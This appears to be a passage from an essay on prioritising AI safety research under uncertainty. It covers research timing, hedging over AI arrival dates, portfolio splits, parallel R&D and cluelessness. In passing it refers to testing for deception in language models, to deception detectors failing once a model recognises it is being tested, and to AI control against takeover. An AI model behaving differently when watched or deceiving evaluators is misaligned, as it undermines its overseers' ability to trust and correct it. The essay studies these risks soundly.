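After choosing a scenario, the team still has to decide what to do now and what to leave for later. Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The main reason to wait is that distant threats are hard to make out, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that experiments become more relevant as advanced AI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that it will use the designs they are testing.

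Ord also gives four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- *Course setting.* If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one.
- *Self-improvement.* People can use a skill or a better-run organisation for longer if they acquire it early.
- *Growth.* An hour spent on recruitment may lead to many more hours of work later, especially if the recruits go on to recruit others.
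- *Serial depth.* Some research has to proceed in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra workers can't do the last stage before the first. Ord was least sure about this reason, because he didn't know how many years ahead such work had to begin.

He thought that direct research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He advised favouring growth and direction over the next decade and doing most of the direct research after that. That decade is now over, and if AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, much of the period he reserved for direct research has already passed.

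A research team's best use of its time can depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the team can spend a year either on direct research or on training recruits, who will do three years of equally good research starting five years from now. Let q be the probability that dangerous AI arrives before the recruits can start. Training them yields an expected 3(1 − q) years of research, compared with one year from direct work, so training is better if q is below two thirds.

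This calculation assumes that a year of research is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that a year is worth more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. If an extra year of research does ten times as much good in that case, direct work is worth 10q + (1 − q), and training recruits is better only if q is below one sixth.

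Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and received eight answers for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of later arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
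| Relevance of present work to the early problem, compared with the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, compared with the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the later problem, compared with the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

If present work does not affect how much work others do, the value of work on early-arrival scenarios relative to work on later-arrival scenarios is the product of the first three ratios. Using the medians, this is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival is more than three times as valuable, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

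Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially, so an extra 1% of work today leaves the total 1% higher forever. The relative value is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later-arrival work about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between these extremes. His firmest conclusion was that the two kinds of work have similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. He also thought that the models weakly favoured putting more effort into early arrival, and that work on later arrival was useful mainly for attracting more work. He thought better estimates of the ratios could be valuable, since different people's answers might give opposite results. Even his firmest conclusion depends on using the medians. Under the assumption of no growth, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and combining all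 the highest gives 153.

Ord's early period runs until 2035. If early and later arrival now seem equally likely and the other medians still hold, work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable as work on later arrival without growth, and 3 times as valuable with it. But the other medians have probably changed. Ord believes that people who specialise in AI risk now hedge strongly against early arrival, which would reduce the tenfold difference in total work.

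### Leaving problems to later AI systems

Another reason to postpone work is that AI systems may soon do it better. *Which questions can't we punt* applies this reasoning to AI strategy ("punt" here means leave for later). The essay defines an early period that ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. It gives a rough estimate of about five years for this, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Research done now will add little to what is produced after that period, so it is mainly useful if it helps people before the period ends or improves the AI research that follows.

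Questions about the early period therefore come first, such as how AI will affect institutions in the next few years, whether AI systems could seek power dangerously before they are superintelligent, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse. The essay recommends postponing most work on dividing up distant galaxies or designing laws for superintelligent agents. It makes an exception for work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to work within existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

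One commenter accepts the reasoning but thinks it is weaker than it looks. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none, the value of working on the question now falls by only about half. If the chance that AI will do the work is 90%, the value falls about tenfold. With logarithmic returns, people should still do 50% as much work in the first case, and 10% as much in the second, as they do on equally important questions that AI won't take over. The commenter doubts that the chance often exceeds 90%, since AI may improve unevenly, people may need answers sooner than they expect, and outsiders may not have access to the best tools.

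One of the essay's writers agreed with the arithmetic but thought that chances above 90% were quite possible, especially for questions that people will face only after much more technological progress. He also suggested asking how much good a person can do in the cases where AI help doesn't arrive. Those cases look worse than the others, but that doesn't settle whether effort makes more difference in them. Making AI help arrive in time might be even more useful.

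Deferral affects the team's programmes differently. If, in every scenario, later AI has a 50% chance of making Programme B's theory redundant, B's expected value at equal probabilities falls from 4 to about 2. Programme C depends partly on governments and inspectors, who won't move 100 times as fast just because researchers do. Another commenter makes this point about defences against biological threats, which need a long lead time as well as good ideas. Programme A's tests for deception are also hard to defer, because people need them to judge whether they can trust an AI system's research.

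METR's work at Anthropic is the strongest reason so far to take deferral seriously, because it attributes most of a large acceleration in AI development to AI itself. But AI development aims to make AI more capable, and a company can often measure whether it has succeeded, while success in strategy and safety theory is much harder to recognise. In Robert Wiblin's summary of his August 2026 interview with Ord, Ord suggests that models have become better at avoiding detectable mistakes, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate. He adds that models have not yet shown they can produce rare creative ideas like those that founded whole approaches to AI. Naam's low estimates of the length of real tasks that AI systems can reliably complete are another reason for caution.

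Deferral also depends on the time between useful AI help and dangerous AI. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast, but only for the last three months, they can do 30 months' worth of work in that time. That may be enough for a set of experiments, but it's far too little for a problem that would have taken people decades. Three months is also too short for negotiations that need a year however good the advice is. The team should defer work that AI can do quickly and people can check easily, and start early on anything that involves long waits or that people will need in order to check the AI.

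### Hedging over a wide range of dates

Ord argues in his 2026 essay that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI, because well-informed experts disagree so much. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, had a broad distribution, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

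The essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when people will be least prepared. Ord thinks governments and universities do far too little of this, but that specialists in AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. Writing a book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Many people's best project is several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss often won't change which they should choose.

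Late arrival would also change which work is useful. By 2035 the industry might have different leading companies and core technologies, and the public might have a very different attitude to regulation. Plans that depend on the details of today's industry would lose value, while some plans that look politically impossible now might become realistic.

A commenter on the forum version of *Broad timelines* argues that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would leave a book with only half its value. The commenter also thinks that early arrival is riskier and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less true.

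Ord wrote before METR's report. If the white-collar automation in the November forecasts counts as transformative, a five-year project loses at least 35% to 65% of its value, and considerably more projects are no longer worth starting. His argument still holds for projects with very large benefits, and for anyone who finds the November forecasts too confident.

The team can check the reader's claim about work remaining useful against its own programmes. As designed, Programme A is a poor hedge against late arrival. Building the more general tests suggested earlier would raise A's payoff in scenario 2 to 4. A's expected value would then be 5.2, even if scenario 2 had a 60% probability and the others 20% each. B would still be better, at 6, but the team would lose much less if it prepared for early arrival and was wrong.

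## Dividing effort among several lines of research

The team could also hedge by running two or three programmes at once. People give four main reasons for this: each line of work has diminishing returns, the estimates behind a single choice may be wrong, early results may show which approach works, and the people involved may disagree about values. These reasons support different ways of dividing the effort, and some of them hardly apply to a team of six.

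### Diminishing returns

If returns are constant, half the grant does half the good, so the expected value of any split is a weighted average of the values for A (5), B (4) and C (4.67). That average can't be higher than 5, so a team that maximises expected value should put the whole grant into A, however small A's lead is.

Suppose instead that a programme with expected value v yields v√s when it receives a share s of the grant, so that a quarter of the grant yields half the benefit. The marginal benefit of a larger share is the derivative, v/(2√s). The team gains by moving money from programmes where this is lower to programmes where it is higher, so at the best split it is equal for all three. √s is then proportional to v, so s is proportional to v². The squares of 5, 4 and 4.67 are 25, 16 and 21.8, which sum to 62.8. The best split is therefore about 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C,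 with an expected value of √62.8, or about 7.9.

| Split of the grant | Expected value, constant returns | Expected value, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Half A, half C | 4.83 | 6.84 |
| Half A, half B | 4.50 | 6.36 |
| A third each | 4.56 | 7.89 |
| 40% A, 25% B, 35% C | 4.63 | 7.92 |

The jump from 5 to 7.9 follows from the assumed curve, so it isn't evidence that splitting is good in practice. A more useful result is that equal thirds do almost as well as the best split, so a funder who is confident that returns diminish this fast needn't settle whether A is better than C.

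A funder who pays for most of a field faces steeply diminishing returns, but returns barely diminish for a single small team. Under the earlier estimates, the team's whole grant adds just 1% to past work on A, so its last year of work is worth about 1% less than its first.

A small team also has to learn new skills and make new contacts for every programme it starts. Suppose this uses a fifth of the grant per programme, a cost the payoff table leaves out, and returns on the remaining money follow the square-root curve. The expected value is then 5.3 for the best split between A and C, 5.0 for the best split among all three programmes, and 4.5 for A alone. If starting each programme uses more than about 32% of the grant, running A alone has the highest expected value even with square-root returns.

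### Protection against a wrong guess

A split can also protect the team if it has misjudged which scenario is likely. With constant returns and no start-up costs, dividing effort equally between A and B gives payoffs of 5, 5 and 3.5 in the three scenarios. The regrets, measured against the best single programme in each scenario, are 5, 4 and 2.5. The maximum regret is therefore 5, compared with 6 for C, which has the lowest maximum regret of the three single programmes. Putting 56% of effort into A and 44% into B reduces the maximum regret to 4.4.

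Splitting the grant also raises the worst payoff. If the team gives two sevenths of the grant to A, two sevenths to B and three sevenths to C, the payoff is 4.57 in every scenario, while C alone can yield as little as 4. So C was the best choice under both rules only if the team had to pick one programme.

This protection lowers the expected value. If the scenarios are equally likely, half A and half B has an expected value of 4.5 instead of 5. Investors often accept a lower average return because losing their savings would hurt them more than doubling the savings would help. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) points out that a philanthropist doesn't have this reason, since failing to do any good has no special consequences comparable to bankruptcy. The team doesn't have it either, because a cut of a hundredth of a percentage point in existential risk is worth as much to the world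 whether the team was certain to achieve it or lucky. Hedging is therefore hard to justify if the team trusts its probabilities, though it makes sense if the team can't defend them.

Start-up costs can also cancel the protection that comes from splitting the grant. If each programme needs more than a sixth of the grant (six months of the whole team's time) to get going, the largest regret under C is again smaller than under an even split between A and B.

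### Trying several approaches in parallel

In the examples so far, the team divides its grant once and learns nothing along the way. If early results reveal which approach is best, it can be better to start several and then drop all but that one. The economist Richard Nelson studied this for the US Air Force. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) retells his example from 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft but can't tell which design will work well.

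Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if it has any. With two prototypes, the chance of at least one good design is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million.

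| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

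Two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had overlooked the option of trying designs one at a time and stopping at the first good one. This saves money but takes longer, so it is better than building three prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should give delay a lot of weight, which favours working in parallel.

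The best-known case is the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1942 the US authorities were backing five ways to produce the fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation, one of the two front-runners in late 1941, proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its plant within a year.

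Parallel research helps much less if the approaches tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two fighter designs share a hidden flaw or strength, so that both are good or both are poor. The chance of at least one good design falls from 64% to 52%, and building two prototypes now costs $94 million, which is more than building one. Two methods for detecting deception in language models could be linked in the same way if both stop working once a model can recognise that it is being tested.

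In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the strategy most clearly worthwhile when people seek a large advance, don't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system. Parts of Programme A fit this description well. Six people could try three kinds of deception test for two months, then keep the one that catches the most models deliberately trained to deceive. The argument is much weaker for the choice between A, B and C. Two months of work on each would not reveal whether AI will arrive early or by which methods, so the team still would not know which programme to keep.

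### Different worldviews

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty. He used the term to explain why Open Philanthropy supported global health, farm animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risk instead of choosing the best of them.

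He begins with the case against dividing donations. By GiveWell's estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns therefore do about 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two kinds of giving are about equally good only if a hen's year is worth close to one ten-thousandth of a person's. One is more likely to be far better than the other, which suggests giving everything to whichever seems better.

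Karnofsky's main reply is that returns diminish. He guesses that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If one unit of money spent on an ordinary worldview does X of good, ten units spent on the best one do 2 × 5X = 10X. Spreading the ten units evenly does 5X + 9X = 14X. If the benefit grows smoothly at the rate he guesses, the best split is uneven, with about 53% going to the best worldview and a little over 5% to each of the others, for a total of about 15.7X.

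The argument works only if the worldviews are of roughly similar value. Once the best is more than nine times as good as the others, backing it alone is better than dividing effort evenly. Karnofsky accepts this condition and says he tends to regard the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in value, for reasons close to cluster thinking, but a reader who takes the factor of 10,000 literally has no reason to agree.

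His second argument doesn't require comparing the worldviews. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that a very rich person should fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. Judged by her own values, the rich person would lose only about half of what she could have achieved, while everyone else would gain a great deal. Funding several causes also has practical benefits, such as having staff who can expand a programme quickly if the funder changes its mind.

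Karnofsky didn't think the approach made sense for someone who gives $100, or even $100,000, a year. It also gives the team little reason to split its grant, because all three programmes serve the same goal and the team's members disagree mainly about facts.

It is fair to criticise the resulting splits as arbitrary. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that he had no detailed method for choosing them, and Open Philanthropy later called its approach "largely intuitive" and asked researchers for something more systematic. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing money between "buckets" according to how probable each worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what would be fair between worldviews.

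These considerations can lead to very different splits. Suppose a funder gives worldview X a probability of 80% and worldview Y 20%, but thinks ten times as much is at stake if Y is right. Splitting the money in proportion to probability gives X 80%. Splitting it in proportion to probability multiplied by stakes gives X 29%, and splitting it equally gives X 50%. An equal split also lets someone increase a favoured worldview's share by describing it as two worldviews.

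An arbitrary split sometimes does little damage. In the example of ten worldviews, an even split achieves 89% of the best possible total benefit. But this comparison makes sense only if the benefits can be added up. If the values behind two worldviews have no common measure, none of the possible splits is best, and the funder needs some other principle, such as choosing the split people would agree to if they didn't know who would be rich.

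### One researcher and a whole field

A field can pursue several approaches even if each researcher works on only one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, meaning how scientists spread themselves over different projects. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain his model and a later version by Michael Strevens. Each project has a success function, which gives its chance of success for any number of scientists working on it. The best division of labour maximises the chance that somebody succeeds, and it can differ from what scientists would choose if each worked on the most promising approach.

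Suppose ten researchers face a problem that exactly one of two methods can solve. The first method has a 70% chance of being the right one, and each researcher who uses the right method has an independent 50% chance of success. If all ten choose the first method because it is probably right, the chance that anyone succeeds is just under 70%. If six use the first method and four use the second, the chance is 97%.

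Kitcher and Strevens argued that self-interest can bring scientists close to the best division. If only the first person to succeed gets credit, and all who succeed are equally likely to be first, researchers have a reason to avoid the crowded method. With seven people on the first method and three on the second, nobody can improve their expected credit by switching, and the chance that someone succeeds is still 96%. Researchers who care only about the result can do slightly better by choosing the method where they would add most to the chance of success.

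By the same reasoning, the team can specialise without worrying that B or C will be neglected, provided that other teams choose differently. But teams that rely on the same estimates may all choose the same line of research. If twenty teams like this one all choose A, they add 360 person-years to the 1,800 already spent, and the expected value of one more team on A falls from 5 to about 4.2, which is below C's 4.67. It would be better for 16 teams to choose A and four to choose C. Teams that can't consult one another could come close to this split by each drawing lots, with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.

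Crowding loses only about 1% of the total benefit in this example, because A and C are so close. Shared mistakes can reduce the benefit much more. Suppose any estimate has a 70% chance of identifying the right programme, and work on the wrong one is useless. If twenty teams make independent estimates, about 14 of them choose correctly. If they all rely on one estimate, there is a 30% chance that they all choose wrongly. The average number of correct choices is the same in both cases, so with constant returns the expected benefit is also the same. With square-root returns, the independent teams do about 19% more good in expectation.

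Teams therefore have a reason not to defer completely to the same survey or forecaster. If every team had followed the ranking in the 2025 expert survey of AI safety research, they would have concentrated on tests of dangerous abilities, partly because of ratings by three or four people.

The models of Kitcher and Strevens also assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg tested this assumption with a computer simulation of 500 scientists, who chose between two projects with equal rewards, one of which was harder and needed more people. When the scientists could see the whole community, most of them worked on the harder project, which was the best arrangement. Muldoon and Weisberg then restricted each scientist's view to colleagues within a certain distance. Once scientists could see only about 37% of the space around them, most chose the easier project.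 Below about 13%, nobody worked on the harder one.

AI safety researchers who work inside companies often can't discuss their projects, and outsiders may learn about a study only when it is published. If the simulation's result applies to AI safety, the field could neglect hard problems because each researcher knows about too few colleagues' projects to notice that the easier problems are already crowded. A public register of current projects would be an easy remedy.

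### Whether researchers should share less

The philosopher Kevin Zollman seems to recommend the opposite, since he found that a community can sometimes learn better if its members communicate less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe his model using doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but all the doctors know is that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and then every round has three steps:

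1. A doctor who thinks the new drug is probably better gives it to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug, which teaches them nothing new.
2. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If every doctor sees every result, a run of misleadingly poor results can lead them all to give up the new drug. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the mistake is permanent. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some of them will probably not see the misleading results and will keep testing. Zollman found that the ring was slower to reach agreement but more likely to agree on the better drug.

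*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) showed that strong initial beliefs can also keep effort divided, because stubborn researchers keep working on an unpopular theory. But a community with both limited communication and extreme beliefs stays divided indefinitely instead of settling on the better theory.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other values and found that less communication helps only when learning is very difficult. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage is below two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%. Larger communities also benefit less from limiting communication. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.1% of the time and the ring 100% of the time, but the fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average and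 the ring needed 1,977, or about five months and 38 years if each round took a week.

The effect may well occur in AI safety research, since many of its communities are small, useful data are scarce and rival approaches are hard to tell apart. But AI safety researchers probably don't have time to learn a hundred times more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some researchers keep exploring an approach that looks unpromising, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. A funder could do the first by guaranteeing several years of support to an unpopular line of work, and everyone would still see all the evidence.

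The historical evidence for Zollman's effect is also weaker than it once seemed. His main example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which turned out to be largely correct. Researchers supposedly abandoned it after 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had largely given up the theory before he published. They doubt that a better example will be easy to find.

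The wider case for diversity is still disputed. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, find errors in another well-known model, by Weisberg and Muldoon, and deny that it shows any benefit from dividing labour.

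Zollman's result is compatible with the case for a register of projects. The doctors in his model do better when they see fewer results, but a register shares plans, and the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's model do worse when they can't see who is working on what. A field can publish everyone's plans and still encourage researchers to judge the results for themselves.

### Portfolios in practice

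Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) planned the company's safety research as a portfolio, meant to cover a wide range of scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, present techniques are enough. In intermediate ones, researchers need to do a lot more work, and in pessimistic ones, the problem may have no solution. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three.

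An Anthropic staff member later explained how projects matched the scenarios. Research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge was meant to help in intermediate scenarios. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure to work out what it is computing, was a high-risk bet aimed partly at pessimistic ones. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's main aim would be to recognise the situation and produce evidence that would persuade others.

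This division is better planned than a list of popular topics, because each project has a scenario in which it matters. But without probabilities for the scenarios or the share of staff on each project, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is putting serious or token effort into the pessimistic case. A company that sells AI systems also has a commercial reason to favour the optimistic case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spreads its money over many outside researchers. It launched a fund of over £15 million in July 2025, described in its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline. The first grants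 went to 60 projects in eight countries and averaged about £450,000.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two goals. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that don't try. Pursuing both is sensible because the first is a safeguard in case the second fails.

The UK AI Security Institute has a separate programme on making society more resilient to AI. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, which is less than a sixth of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. These are only two programmes at one institute, so the comparison doesn't show how the whole field divides its money. But someone who thinks society's resilience matters as much as safe design has grounds to ask for more resilience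 funding.

A portfolio with many projects can be less diverse than it looks. If each of 60 projects has an independent 2% chance of a major success, the chance of at least one is 70%. Suppose instead that they all depend on one premise with a 50% chance of being true, such as that researchers can learn how to control very capable systems by studying today's weaker ones. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 46%. A funder who wants diversity should therefore look at what the projects assume as well as what they study.

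### An excuse for weak work

A funder can defend almost any grant as part of a portfolio, by calling a project that looks unlikely to work a long shot, or one that matters only in a strange scenario a hedge. The square-root formula makes this worse because it never excludes anything. A Programme D with an expected value of 1, a fifth of A's, would still receive 1.6% of the money. Under a square-root curve, the first pound spent on any line of work is extremely productive, which is rarely true of real research. For the team, 1.6% is about a tenth of one person's time, too little to achieve anything useful.

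In 2016, Open Philanthropy under Karnofsky funded "reasonably strong" opportunities in promising or neglected causes but looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. This lower standard may be right if early grants help a new field to grow, but it also makes it easier for poor projects to get money.

Funding is best divided among lines of research when moving money from one to another would not increase the total good done. A grant therefore belongs in the portfolio only if the same money would do no more good elsewhere, after counting what the project adds in scenarios that other projects don't cover. A project that is unlikely to succeed can pass this test if success would be valuable enough, but one with poor methods can't, because a better team could pursue the same idea.

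The test relies on the same uncertain estimates as every other method, so a funder who wants to approve a project can usually find numbers that justify it. This is harder if the funder writes down in advance which scenario the project is for and what result would end the funding. Diversity also helps a field most when it is temporary, so a funder who never drops a project loses that advantage.

Karnofsky hoped that a funder could judge a portfolio by its record even when most grants fail. If ten independent causes each have a 20% chance of a major success, the chance that all ten fail is 11%, so ten failures would be a fairly strong sign that the funder had been too optimistic. In work on existential risk, nobody can observe the catastrophes that a project prevented, so funders have to rely on intermediate results, such as whether a test catches deception in models that researchers trained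 to deceive. Programme B produces few results of this kind, so a funder who includes it for balance will find it hard to know when to stop funding it.

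## Whether any ranking of options can be justified

Dividing effort, like the earlier methods, assumes that the team can justify calling one choice better than another. Some philosophers doubt this, because they suspect that people who try to improve the whole long-term future are clueless about which of two options has the better total consequences. If they are right, more careful estimates of the payoffs of Programmes A, B and C may not help.

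### Consequences nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in a 2000 paper. If the value of an act depends on its consequences, all of them count, however remote. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates this with a priest's story in which a boy in Passau saves the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Trivial acts can have huge effects too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. Both people get home slightly later, and on the way they delay others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

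Such effects tend to accumulate rather than cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total is on average about 80 units away from zero. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

Greaves denies that unforeseeable effects make it impossible to choose. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to the birth of a dictator, there is another in which not helping her does, and nobody has evidence for one over the other. If the two are equally probable, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the foreseeable effects remain. Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probability to possibilities they can't tell apart. The principle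 gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities, as the team found when a colleague split a scenario in two. Greaves grants this but thinks the principle is still reasonable in cases like the old lady's.

She calls these cases simple. In a complex case, people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Her example is bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the future population, but there is some evidence that it reduces it, and it's unclear whether a larger population would be good. The reasons on each side differ in kind, so we have no reason to assume they balance exactly.

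The team faces both simple and complex cases. Its choice of Tuesday or Wednesday for a weekly meeting will change who is born in the next century, but the team can ignore this because it is a simple case. Whether making present models safer would make dangerous systems arrive sooner is a complex case, because Wei Dai's argument about visible problems and the objections to it give reasons on both sides.

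### The maximality rule

Mogensen compares a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which by GiveWell's 2018 estimate saved a young child's life for about $4,500, with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The malaria donation looks far better until one counts the indirect effects, which are probably much larger than the direct ones and much harder to assess.

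He represents the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions and then applies the maximality rule:

- Option X is better than option Y only if X has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set.
- A person may choose any option unless another available option is better than it in this sense.

The nets are the better choice under some functions in the donor's set and the wishes are better under others, so the rule permits either donation. Mogensen presents this as a challenge to the usual rankings of charities and causes, but doesn't claim that it is unanswerable.

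The rule is just as permissive about the team's programmes. Suppose the team is sure that scenario 3, an agreed slowdown, has a 20% probability, but knows only that scenario 1, early arrival through present methods, has a probability between 20% and 60%. Scenario 2 has the remaining probability.

| Probability of scenario 1 | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Expected value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
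| 20% | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Programme B is the best of the three at 20%, and A is the best at 60%. C is always worth 4.4, which ranks it second at both percentages. No programme is better than another across the whole range, so the team may choose any of the three.

Evidence that scenario 1 has a probability of at least 35% would settle the choice, because A would then beat both of the others under every remaining function. Raising A's value by half a point in every scenario would not settle it. A would then be worth between 3.9 and 7.5, and the rule would still permit all three options. The options are therefore incomparable rather than exactly equal, since any bonus, however small, would decide between equal options.

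The rule is attractive because it never produces a preference that the evidence doesn't support. Mogensen admits that it also permits some options that are not the best under any function. C is one of these, because A is better than C if scenario 1 is more than about 31% likely, and B is better than C if it is less than about 38% likely, so at least one of them is always better than C. A stricter alternative, the liberal rule, permits only options that are best under at least one function, so it would exclude C.

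### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Mogensen's donor is unsure about the probabilities of outcomes she can describe. Anthony DiGiovanni extends the problem to outcomes and considerations that nobody has thought of. He developed the argument in a series of essays in 2025, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces it to three premises about "impartial" choices, which count everybody's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live:

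1. *Normative premise.* To justify preferring one option to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the option follows a sensible rule of thumb.
2. *Conceptual premise.* If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no reason to expect that her idealised self would favour either option, or would call them equal. Choosing an exact value, or insisting on a best guess, would be arbitrary.
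3. *Empirical premise.* Everyone's understanding of the total consequences really is that coarse, for every pair of options.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Someone who accepts the argument can still keep promises, tell the truth and look after the people they love, because the reasons for doing these things don't depend on a calculation about the whole future.

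The third premise is the boldest because it covers every pair of options. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) supports it with the example of AI control, work on safeguards that stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries. He thinks such a project might change the probability that AI takes over and colonises space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. It might do harm by speeding up AI development or making companies complacent. It might also change the probability that benevolent people shape the long-term future by anything from −0.5 to +1 points. He says these figures are "pulled out of thin air" and argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ones.

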